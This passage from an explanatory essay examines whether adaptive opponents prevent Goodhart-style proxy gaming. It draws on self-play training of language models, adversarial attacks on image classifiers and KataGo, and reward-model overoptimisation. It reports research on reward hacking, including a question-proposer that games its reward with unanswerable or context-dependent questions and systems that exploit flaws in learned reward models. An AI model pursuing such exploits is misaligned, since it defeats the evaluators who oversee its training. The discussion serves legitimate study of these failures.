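These guarantees describe the end of training, but a system learns step by step, from whatever opponent it currently faces. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) analyses a simple way to learn a game by playing it repeatedly. The learner gives each available strategy a weight and chooses strategies in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies every weight by $\beta^{\text{loss}}$, where $\beta$ is a number below 1 and the loss is what that strategy would have suffered in that round, so it chooses strategies that would have done badly less often.

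Let $n$ be the number of strategies and $T$ the number of rounds, with every loss between 0 and 1. Freund and Schapire prove that, for a suitable $\beta$, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed mixture in hindsight by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}} + \frac{\ln n}{T}.$$

This holds whatever the opponent does. People call such methods no-regret learning because the excess shrinks towards zero. "Regret" here means the shortfall against the best fixed mixture over the whole sequence, so it differs from the regret in PAIRED.

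If the opponent makes its strongest reply in every round, the average of all the mixtures the learner has used is close to a minimax strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as a loss of 0, a tie as 1/2 and a defeat as 1, the minimax value is 1/2, which a player can guarantee by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. After 10,000 rounds, the learner's average mixture has an expected loss of at most 0.515 against any opponent. With a million strategies, the excess over the minimax value after the same number of rounds would still be at most about 0.054. The learner must know after each round how every strategy would have done. It must also keep a separate weight for each strategy, which a neural network can't do for every way it might play.

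The average is essential. Suppose a designer trains each new player to beat only the previous one. If the first plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each player always beats its predecessor, but after three apparent improvements the designer is back at the start. A player that picks one of these versions at random for each game is much harder to exploit than any single version.

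Gentler learning rules have the same problem. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves that when Hedge, essentially Freund and Schapire's method, plays rock-paper-scissors against itself from any unequal mixture of all three moves, its current mixture moves ever further from equal. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) cites earlier work by Bailey and Piliouras for a drift towards the boundary, where at least one strategy has almost disappeared. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) gives a similar result for a different algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, whose average play in rock-paper-scissors approaches the equal mixture while its latest play never settles.

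So a designer who keeps only the newest version may lose most of the theorem's guarantee. Cycles have also appeared in experiments with trained game-playing systems.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) show that any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Some games have no cyclic part. In these purely transitive games, each player has a rating, and the result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player who improves against one opponent therefore improves against all of them, so training against a single fixed opponent would in principle be enough.

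An adaptive opponent can also help because a weak, fixed one soon stops giving useful feedback, a problem that has little to do with Goodhart's law. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 800 points above a fixed opponent already expects to score 99%, and another 50 points would add only a quarter of a percentage point. Against an equal opponent, the same 50 points would add about seven percentage points. Self-play avoids the problem by supplying a stronger opponent as the player improves.

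In a purely cyclic game, gains against some players always come with losses against others, so one player is stronger than another only relative to particular opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues think that few games are entirely cyclic or entirely free of cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) separates the cyclic part of a game from the rest by sorting strategies into ranked groups, where a larger group indicates more cycling at that level. For games with strong cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues recommend training a population of players and judging it as a whole. Their population methods did far better than self-play on two games in which players divide limited resources between several contests.

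### Whether the proxy has only moved

The commenter who replied to Sudhir said that the proxy merely moves to whoever evaluates the contest or selects the hard cases. This treats the two jobs alike, but mistakes in evaluating the contest have different effects from mistakes in selecting the cases.

A selector makes mistakes by leaving things out. When an examiner never asks about C, the true goal falls to 0.47, and a student who learns the examiner's habits is exploiting a proxy in the ordinary way, so the reply is right that selection becomes part of the measure. But the student's marks on A and B are still accurate, and extra selectors can test what the first one omits. If one never asks about C and another never asks about A, a student who has to face both must prepare for everything. Adding a selector can only lower the worst-case mark or leave it unchanged, so it never weakens the guarantee.

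An evaluator's mistakes do more damage because they give credit for no work, and adding examiners doesn't help if they all rely on the same marker. But the marker doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the marker catches a fake answer with probability $p$ and gives it zero. A fake then scores $1-p$ on average, while a student who prepares honestly for all three kinds scores 0.58 whatever the examiner asks. Once the marker catches more than about 42% of fakes, faking scores less than honest preparation, and the student does best by preparing equally for all three kinds, just as with a perfect marker.

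The relevant $p$ is the catch rate for the best fake the student can find, and a capable student may search for a long time. An opponent, such as the other side in a debate, can raise $p$ by pointing out the fake to the marker. Experiments with judges test whether this works.

The reply therefore refutes the strong reading of Sudhir's claim, that adaptation removes the need for a reliable evaluator. Adversarial examples also need an evaluator, because a close-up of the sun that a detector labels as a cat is useful for training only if somebody can tell that it isn't a cat. Checking the label is easy for a photograph, but the equivalent check may be very hard for a long legal argument.

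The reply doesn't apply to games such as Go, where the rules decide the winner and winning is all the designer wants, because there is no evaluator to fool. It also doesn't show that changing the proxy is pointless. A person who can't write down what makes a good answer may still recognise a specific mistake when somebody points it out, and then the new proxy is better than the old one.

### Attacks on the system and attacks on the measure

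John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, thinks adversarial examples have little in common with Goodhart's law beyond a system doing badly on some inputs. He considers the comparison no more than an intuition pump. An adversarial example needs an attacker, whereas with Goodhart's law the system itself chooses an input to maximise something.

He also argues that adversarial examples will never run out. Suppose one model is right 99% of the time, another is right 99.9% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first is wrong and the second right on about 1% of inputs, and the reverse happens on about 0.1%. So when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the weaker model is wrong about 10 times in 11. Anyone with the better model can find successful attacks by looking for disagreements, so a complete defence would require perfect accuracy.

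A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that this proves too much, because a picture of the sun is far from any image an attacker would plausibly start with and shouldn't count as an adversarial example. Maxwell replied that he was using a broader definition, which covers any input someone can deliberately find that makes a classifier fail. The broader definition suits Sudhir's claim better, since his opponents may use whatever works. Maxwell's argument guarantees the constant supply of hard cases Sudhir wants, but it also implies that the supply never ends, so a system can keep learning from its opponents and still have weaknesses.

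Maxwell proposed a contest closer to Goodhart's law. A program receives examples of a function's values, possibly with errors, and has to find an input where the function is high. Its score is its regret, the true maximum minus the value at the chosen input. Most inputs have negative values, and the program can decline to choose and receive a value of zero, so it has a reason to be cautious. The organisers can also restrict the choice to a region with few or no examples. The usual adversarial example is the special case where the region contains only two points, both chosen to deceive the program. Maxwell regards this case as artificial, because real choices are rarely limited to two options, one of which is a trap.

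In a 2017 comment on Arbital, *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, Sören Mind made the comparison that Maxwell doubts. Suppose a neural network estimates how good a situation is, and an AI system looks for the situation with the highest estimate. The AI is then searching for inputs that make the estimator go wrong, which Mind calls "just the standard problem of adversarial examples".

Maxwell and Mind describe attacks on different things. In ordinary adversarial training, an opponent attacks the system, which becomes harder to beat, whereas in Mind's example the system attacks the measure. Training the system to withstand attacks does not correct errors in the measure. To use adversarial training against Goodhart's law when the payoff is a learned proxy, a designer has to apply it to the measure, by finding answers the measure overrates and correcting it.

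How well that can work depends partly on how much neural networks can be hardened against attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, takes a more worried view than Maxwell's. It says that all contemporary machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack and that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. If a learned judge or reward model sets the payoff, the system being trained has a strong incentive to attack it.

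### Opponents who respond after training

In Sudhir's picture, opponents adapt while the system is still learning. Often they adapt only afterwards. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, criticise AI development that treats the rest of the world as a fixed source of feedback. They call a system *self-undermining* when the change that most quickly improves its performance in training makes its performance after release worse. If $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable settings, the formal condition is

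$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0,$$

where each $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which that measure of performance rises fastest. The condition holds when the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart.

Rock-paper-scissors provides a small example. Suppose that records of past games show people playing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A program plays paper on purpose in a share $\theta$ of its games and chooses at random in the rest. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a defeat, it would average $0.1\theta$ points a game against the players in the records, so the records favour playing paper every time. But suppose that the real opponents notice, and a share $\theta$ of them switch to scissors. The program's average becomes

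$$0.1\theta - 1.1\theta^2.$$

This peaks when $\theta$ is about 4.5% and turns negative above about 9%. A program that always plays paper looks best on the records but loses every real game.

Trivedi and colleagues give conditions under which this must happen. The other players must make their best reply to the system, and their replies must change smoothly as the system does. The pattern that the system exploits must last only while the others keep their old habits, and changing those habits must hurt the system. Finally, their response must be large enough to outweigh the direct benefit. In the example, if fewer than 4.5% of opponents switched even when the program always played paper, the program would keep gaining as it played paper more often.

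Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke stronger responses, which is plausible but doesn't follow from these conditions. The result also concerns the system's own performance, not whether that performance is good for the public. If a system is good at exploiting people, its failure once they adapt may be welcome.

This seems to support Sudhir, because the trouble comes from training against opponents who never respond. If the program had trained against people who could switch to scissors, it would have learned to hold back. Trivedi and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating systems against opponents who adjust to them. But they also cite pricing algorithms that adapted to one another and charged more than the competitive price, without explicit communication. Each algorithm was pursuing profit and none gained by exposing the others' overcharging, so their adaptation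 did not help customers. An opponent helps only if it gains when the system fails at the true goal.

Trivedi and colleagues point out that opponents who adjust also make scores harder to compare. If a program wins 55% of its games one month and 52% the next, it may have got worse, or its opponents may have improved. The designer can find out by playing both versions against the same frozen set of opponents. This is a fixed test again, but it is fairly safe as long as the designer uses it rarely, doesn't train on the results, and includes opponents who beat each version in different ways.

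## Experiments where a rule or a known answer decides the result

When a game engine determines the winner of a poker hand, or a program compares an answer with the correct one, there is no fallible judge for a player to exploit. Such experiments test the rest of Sudhir's claim, that an adaptive opponent makes a system learn something that a fixed opponent would not. Even in these experiments, a win is a proxy if the player can alter the game's record.

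### A language model that plays itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small games, then tested them on mathematics and science questions. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a negotiation in which two players trade goods that are worth different amounts to each player. Kuhn poker is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and decides whether to bet, call or fold.

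A single model plays both sides. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and at the end the game engine awards 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw. Training then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. *Stratagem* (2026), a later method that builds on this one, describes such games as attractive because they provide a clear training signal without human annotators or a reward model.

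The designers didn't want a champion at noughts and crosses, though. They wanted a model that reasons better in general, so the game result was an exact measure of winning but only a proxy for their goal. They checked the goal with eight reasoning benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. They also trained a comparison group to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The average benchmark scores were:

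| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better every time. When Liu and colleagues retrained the smallest model with three random seeds, it scored 44.5 again (± 0.5).

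Only base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, made large gains. The last two models had already had such training, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. So part of the base models' gain may come from learning to work through a problem and give an answer in the expected form. Imitation alone, with no opponent to adapt to, produced more than half of the smallest model's improvement.

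Self-play had a clearer advantage when the games changed. Liu and colleagues tried the models on a 5×5 board, poker with five cards and a negotiation over eight goods instead of five. Against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the imitator's average win rate fell from 39.1% on the original games to 18.4% on the larger ones, while the self-play model's fell from 47.1% to 36.1%. More of what the imitator had learned was apparently specific to the original games.

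### What the fixed opponents show

The important comparison for Sudhir's claim is between self-play and training against a fixed opponent. Liu and colleagues used three fixed opponents: a random player and the language models Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model, playing a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% at the same steps.

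Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the first model was exploiting Gemini's habits while the second kept learning, but the win rates can't support that conclusion. A player facing a recent copy of itself will win about half its games whether it is improving quickly or has stopped learning. And a player that is getting better at the game should also win more and more often against a fixed opponent.

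In the paper's own data, the self-play model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4% over 400 training steps, although the model never trained against Gemini. A separate evaluation measured a rise from 18.2% to 47.1%. Because the model had no chance to learn how Gemini plays, this improvement doesn't count as exploitation of Gemini.

The benchmarks are better evidence. The comparison covers only models trained on Kuhn poker, all starting from the smallest base model:

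| Training opponent | Average of eight benchmarks | AMC 2023 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| Mistral | 29.6 | 31.6 | 43.6 |
| Gemini | 33.4 | 29.8 | 55.5 |
| Itself | 43.4 | 61.2 | 57.7 |

Training against Gemini left the model's average score almost unchanged, but its score rose 8 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and fell nearly 13 points on AMC 2023, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model did learn something useful from a fixed opponent, and it came close to the self-play model on MMLU-Pro, but it was far behind in mathematics.

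Self-play scored about 10 points higher on the designers' actual goal. It is less clear that the opponent's *adaptation* caused the improvement, because the opponents also differed in strength. At step 16 the model lost every game to Gemini, which gave it little to learn from, since uniform losses don't show which moves were better. In self-play, the two sides are evenly matched from the start and stay that way. A fairer control would use a series of frozen opponents, each about as strong as the learner at that stage.

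*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two explanations, though this wasn't its purpose. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on six games including Connect Four, Nim and liar's dice. Its training opponent was a random player, a copy of itself, or a search program of adjustable strength. Before training, the model won 56.6% of its games against the random player, about half against itself, and between 35.2% and 5.4% against the search program, depending on how far ahead it searched.

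They then tested each trained model against the random player, the search program at full strength, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model trained on games against itself had the highest average win rate. Stronger search programs made worse training opponents, even though the full-strength one was also used in the test.

But Zhang and colleagues collected all the games before training on them. The opponent in their self-play games was a copy of the untrained model and never changed while the model learned. Their result therefore supports using an evenly matched opponent, which need not be adaptive. They suggest that games between equals produce a wider variety of moves, with a better balance of good and bad ones, whereas a much stronger player keeps winning in the same few ways. When they duplicated moves from games against a weak version of the search program to match the number from self-play, the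 trained model got worse, which fits this explanation because copies add no variety.

A fixed opponent that starts out as strong as the learner is useful only until the learner surpasses it, while self-play keeps the two evenly matched. Much of the benefit of self-play in these experiments may come from this even matching, and less from having an opponent that searches for the learner's weaknesses.

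One result in Liu and colleagues' data shows that testing models against a fixed opponent can fail to reveal large differences between them. In Pig, a dice game not used in training, players keep rolling to collect points but lose that turn's points if they roll a 1. Against Gemini, the fixed opponent, a model trained only on poker won 98.8% of its games of Pig, and a model trained only on negotiation won 98.6%. When the models trained on single games played one another at Pig, the poker model won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation model won 1.1%.

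### Questions that a model writes for itself

In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the opponent is a question-setter. One copy of a language model, the proposer, receives an answer, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd". It searches a copy of Wikipedia for related facts and turns them into a difficult question. Another copy, the solver, sees only the question and has to find the answer with the same search tool. The solver earns a point if it succeeds, and the proposer's reward rises with the solver's failure rate.

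The correct answer is known from the start, although a language model decides whether the solver's wording matches it. This leaves much less room for deception than judging an essay would. The proposer can still cheat easily by writing a question that doesn't lead to the answer, so that the solver fails every time and the proposer gets the maximum score.

Lu and colleagues therefore check every question before using it. They give the solver the documents that the proposer found, ask it to answer from those alone, and discard the question if it can't. The proposer gains nothing from impossible questions, so the check serves roughly the same purpose as the regret-based reward in PAIRED.

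The proposer could still get round the check by writing questions that made sense only alongside their source documents. Given five biographies, for example, it could write "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The question has a definite answer within those biographies, but a solver searching all of Wikipedia cannot tell which people it is about. Lu and colleagues made this harder by adding four unrelated documents to the check, so that a question had to identify its own subject. On simpler question sets, the trained solver scored 49.5 without any check, 58.5 with the plain check and 60.0 with the four added documents. On questions that require several steps, it scored 36.7, 38.2 and 41.6. Adding seven unrelated documents instead of four made the results worse, because the extra text interfered with the solver's answers during the check.

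They also tested training only one side. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, their starting model averaged 41.5. Training the solver against a fixed proposer raised the average to 44.2, while training only the proposer raised it only to 41.7. Training both together raised it to 49.5.

The solver that faced the fixed proposer is an example of overoptimisation. Its success rate in training quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, but its scores on two benchmarks outside the training rose at first and then fell. When both sides learned, the solver's training reward rose and later dipped slightly, but its benchmark gains lasted. Lu and colleagues attribute the dip to harder questions from an improving proposer. They couldn't have inferred this from the training reward alone, because a solver that was getting worse would have produced the same dip.

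This is better evidence for Sudhir's view than the poker comparison is. The fixed proposer started out as a copy of the solver, so a mismatch in strength doesn't explain the early results, and the solver's later decline looks like overfitting to one style of question. It still doesn't show that the proposer had to target the solver's weaknesses. A large set of fixed questions, sorted from easy to hard, might have kept the solver improving too.

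### Attacks on image classifiers

Adversarial training has its longest record in image recognition. The correct label of each picture is known, and the opponent is a search procedure that alters the picture slightly to make the classifier go wrong. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the problem up as a game:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

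Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its label, $\theta$ is the classifier's settings and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the wrong label. The opponent adds a change $\delta$ that alters each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$. The designer then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and the opponent searches for a new $\delta$.

Tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs, show how much the result depends on the opponent's skill. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the opponent could change each by up to 8, which people barely notice. The weak attack took one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The strong attack took many smaller steps and recalculated the direction each time.

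| Training | Accuracy on normal pictures | Under the weak attack | Under the strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the weak attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against the strong attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The classifier in the middle row faced an opponent that recalculated its attack for every new version of the classifier. It learned to resist that opponent almost completely but had no resistance to a better one. It even classified pictures more accurately under the weak attack than it classified normal pictures, which suggests that it had learned to recognise traces of the attack. This is Goodhart's law with an adaptive opponent, and it happened because the opponent couldn't find the worst-case attack.

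Training against the strong attack produced real robustness but lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about 8 points. Progress since then has been steady but slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported a classifier that kept about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard group of four attacks used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences. They estimated that with bigger models and more data, this accuracy would level off near 90%.

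They also showed some of the altered pictures to people, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% as well. In a small share of cases, the opponent's attack had changed the picture so much that the known answer, its original label, was no longer correct. A classifier that gives such a picture its original label is wrong but is scored as right.

Another gap is that the formula above allows only small changes in colour values, while an opponent could also rotate a picture slightly or change a few pixels a great deal. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain that training against one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to others and sometimes makes a classifier more vulnerable to them. They prove that some trade-off between kinds of robustness is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. The classifiers they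 trained against several kinds of attack at once were never as robust as those trained against only one kind.

In the exam example, facing an extra examiner could only increase a student's guaranteed knowledge. Likewise, a classifier trained on several attacks has a better worst case over all of them. But the student could always spread the same revision time more evenly, whereas training a classifier against each new attack weakens its defences against the old ones. The generalisation that Sudhir hopes for is only partial, since image classifiers generalise well to new pictures under the same kind of attack but much less well to new kinds of attack.

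### When one side dominates

The commenter who warned Sudhir that one side tends to dominate compared his proposal to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce realistic images. One network, the generator, makes pictures. Another, the discriminator, sees both real and generated pictures and estimates how likely each is to be real. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

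The generator depends on the discriminator for guidance. Let $D$ be the probability that the discriminator gives to a generated picture being real, and write it as $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the raw score inside the network. In the original version of the game the generator tries to lower $\log(1-D)$, and the slope of this quantity with respect to $s$ is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log(1-D) = -D.$$

When the discriminator is undecided, $D$ is 0.5 and the slope has size 0.5. If the discriminator becomes very good and gives the picture a probability of 0.001, the slope is 500 times smaller, so the generator gets almost no signal when it most needs to improve. To fix this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed having the generator raise $\log D$ instead. This still rewards it for fooling the discriminator, but the slope becomes $1-D$, which is 0.999 when $D$ is 0.001.

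Language models that learn from wins and losses have a similar problem. In Lu and colleagues' method, the solver tries each question several times and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, these differences are zero. With eight independent attempts and a 50% success rate, all eight have the same result on about one question in 128. This rises to 43% of questions at a 90% success rate and 92% at a 99% success rate. The solver therefore learns nothing from most of its opponent's questions when it almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

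Evenly matched players can fail to settle as well. Suppose one player controls a number $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be small, while the other controls $y$ and wants it to be large. The balance point is at $x = y = 0$. If both players move at once, each taking a small step $\eta$ in the direction that helps them most, then the new values satisfy

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

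When both players move at the same time, they spiral outwards from the balance point. With a step of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from it after 1,000 rounds as at the start. If they take turns instead, they circle the balance point without reaching it, which is similar to the cycling in rock-paper-scissors but continuous.

The University of Maryland's *Why are GANs hard to train?* attributes the difficulty to the shape of the problem. Ordinary training descends to a minimum and stays there, whereas adversarial training looks for a saddle point, a minimum for one player and a maximum for the other. The search can move away from that point if one player's steps overpower the other's. The usual methods, in which the players update in turn, do not reliably converge, and when they do, the outcome often depends heavily on step size.

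In the commenter's comparison with predators, hunger normally keeps them from wiping out their prey. This check can fail, because predators that can live on several species may hunt one to extinction without going hungry. An opponent rewarded only for winning is similar, since it loses nothing when the system it faces stops learning. Experimenters have found several checks on such opponents that work reasonably well.

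In Liu and colleagues' games, the same model plays both sides, so neither side can get far ahead of the other. Sharing one model may not always be the best arrangement. *SPADE* (2026) describes an earlier method, R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver start as copies of one model and then train separately. According to its developers, the separate copies did better than a single shared model, but progress levelled off after a few rounds.

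Even when both players use the same network, the game itself can favor one of them, for example by giving an advantage to whoever moves first. By the end of Liu and colleagues' training, the first player won 62.4% of self-play games and the second 37.6%. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the first player could expect about 0.25 points a game and the second −0.25. A method that reinforces moves in proportion to the final score would then, on average, encourage the first player's moves and discourage the second player's, regardless of their quality.

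Liu and colleagues correct for this by keeping a running average $b$ of the rewards for each role in each game and training on the difference:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b,$$

where $R$ is the reward from the latest game. A win from the weaker position now counts for more than a win from the stronger one. When they left this correction out, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning before its moves, and at around step 150 its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The correction kept the scores rising. It treats a different fault from the one the commenter had in mind, though, because no side was dominating. The training signal was too noisy, and the model drifted into short, empty answers.

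The most elaborate remedy comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league of players used to train it. The main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past members of the league, with more games against those that were hard to beat. The remaining 15% went to old opponents they could no longer beat and to past exploiters, which were specialists trained to find weaknesses rather than to be good at StarCraft in general. Some exploiters looked only for weaknesses in the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

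When Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the design, plain self-play still produced a player with a high rating, but it lost more often to some of its own earlier versions. Adding exploiters made the league harder to exploit and raised the main agents' ratings. The full system ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. The league is a fair test of Sudhir's idea, because the exploiters were rewarded for finding faults and the main agents for repairing them. However, it required many opponents, old and new, rather than one smart opponent.

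### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The rules of Go determine exactly who wins, and the best Go programs learned from millions of games against themselves and became far stronger than any human. If adaptive opponents remove all serious weaknesses in any setting, they should do so in Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat one fixed opponent, KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though human amateurs can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked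 against other Go programs.

An earlier attack exploited the scoring rules. KataGo stopped playing when it evaluated the game as won, but under the computer rules it had not secured all its territory, so the adversary won on points. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality, since human players would have agreed that KataGo was winning. The ring attack is harder to dismiss, because KataGo loses a large group of stones that any careful amateur would have saved.

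A weak amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every amateur who doesn't know the ring attack. KataGo's superhuman rating was correct for its usual opponents. Self-play had produced that rating without finding the attack, because a copy of KataGo also wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and so has no reason to steer the game towards it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences against the attack. The first was to train KataGo on positions that people had built to illustrate the attack. The second was to train it over repeated rounds, in which a new adversary attacked it and it learned to resist. The third was to train a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks well, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against it.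 Most of the successful new attacks were further variations on the ring.

The repeated rounds closely match Sudhir's proposal, with an exact payoff and an opponent whose only job is to expose faults. After each round the system could handle the attacks it had seen, but it still hadn't learned the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. A faulty judge can't explain this failure, because the rules of Go decide who wins. Tseng and colleagues point to a lack of variety in the attacks used for training and to defences that generalise poorly from them.

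Self-play still made KataGo strong enough to beat the best human players, and no fixed set of Go problems has ever produced a program that strong. But the guarantee from the minimax value covers every opponent, whereas KataGo's excellent results are against opponents who play roughly as it does. Those results can satisfy a designer who cares about average play, but not one who expects determined attackers.

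### Partners who spoil the game

In all these contests, except for some trades in the negotiation game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative tasks, by contrast, an opponent can lower the system's score just by refusing to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this *self-sabotage*, because the opponent also lowers its own score.

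In one small example, a player chooses A or B and an adversarial partner then chooses a reply. One reply, E, gives −1 whatever the player has chosen. The adversarial partner will always pick E, and the player learns nothing because A and B do equally badly against it. E has the same effect in this cooperative game as walling off the goal has in a maze.

Ordinary self-play avoids sabotage, but because the two copies of the model share a reward, each works around the other's faults instead of exposing them. In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together, a pair trained by self-play scored 240 points. Both cooks had learned to move clockwise around the kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues found a partner that moved anticlockwise, which is equally sensible, and the score with that partner fell to 4.6.

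They found this partner by restricting the adversary to behavior that would be best with *some* possible partner. In the small example, this rules out E, which is never a good reply to anything. The adversary can still choose D, which suits a player who picks B and hurts one who picks A. The player then learns to mix A and B equally, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any sensible partner.

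To apply the restriction to neural networks, Lauffer and colleagues add a third network, the manipulator. They train the adversary only to do well with the manipulator, so training doesn't reward it for sabotage. They train the manipulator to behave in ways that lead the adversary to learn habits that cause trouble for the player being tested. They discard the manipulator after training.

In the game used to compare the methods, two players score by collecting coins of the same colour and can't see each other's position. Ordinary adversarial training ended with a score of zero because the adversary collected no coins. With the restriction, the trained player scored 0.65 in training, and 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of sensible attack. A player trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training but only 0.16 against one of the attacks. That attack was designed to find partners with whom the player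 does badly although another player could do well.

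## Experiments with learned reward models

Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no game engine to score them and no correct answer to compare with. For these tasks, engineers usually train language models against a reward model. The reward is then a learned proxy, so an adaptive opponent helps only if it exposes errors in the reward model and somebody corrects them.

In the usual kind of reward model, the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers predict which one people will choose through

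$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it predicts 88%. The language model in training, called the policy, then generates answers, and reinforcement learning makes those with high rewards more likely. A simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $n$ answers, and the engineers keep the one with the highest reward.

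The reward model can misjudge new kinds of answers because people compared only answers from an earlier version of the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. Suppose nearly all the compared answers had between 50 and 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model may learn that extra words always help. A policy that writes 900 words then earns a higher reward, and no comparison in the data could have taught the reward model otherwise. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Training itself causes it, because gains in reward tend to move the answers further from the ones people compared.

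### The first overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimised before this happens. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the true goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised answers against each of them while tracking the gold score.

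The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

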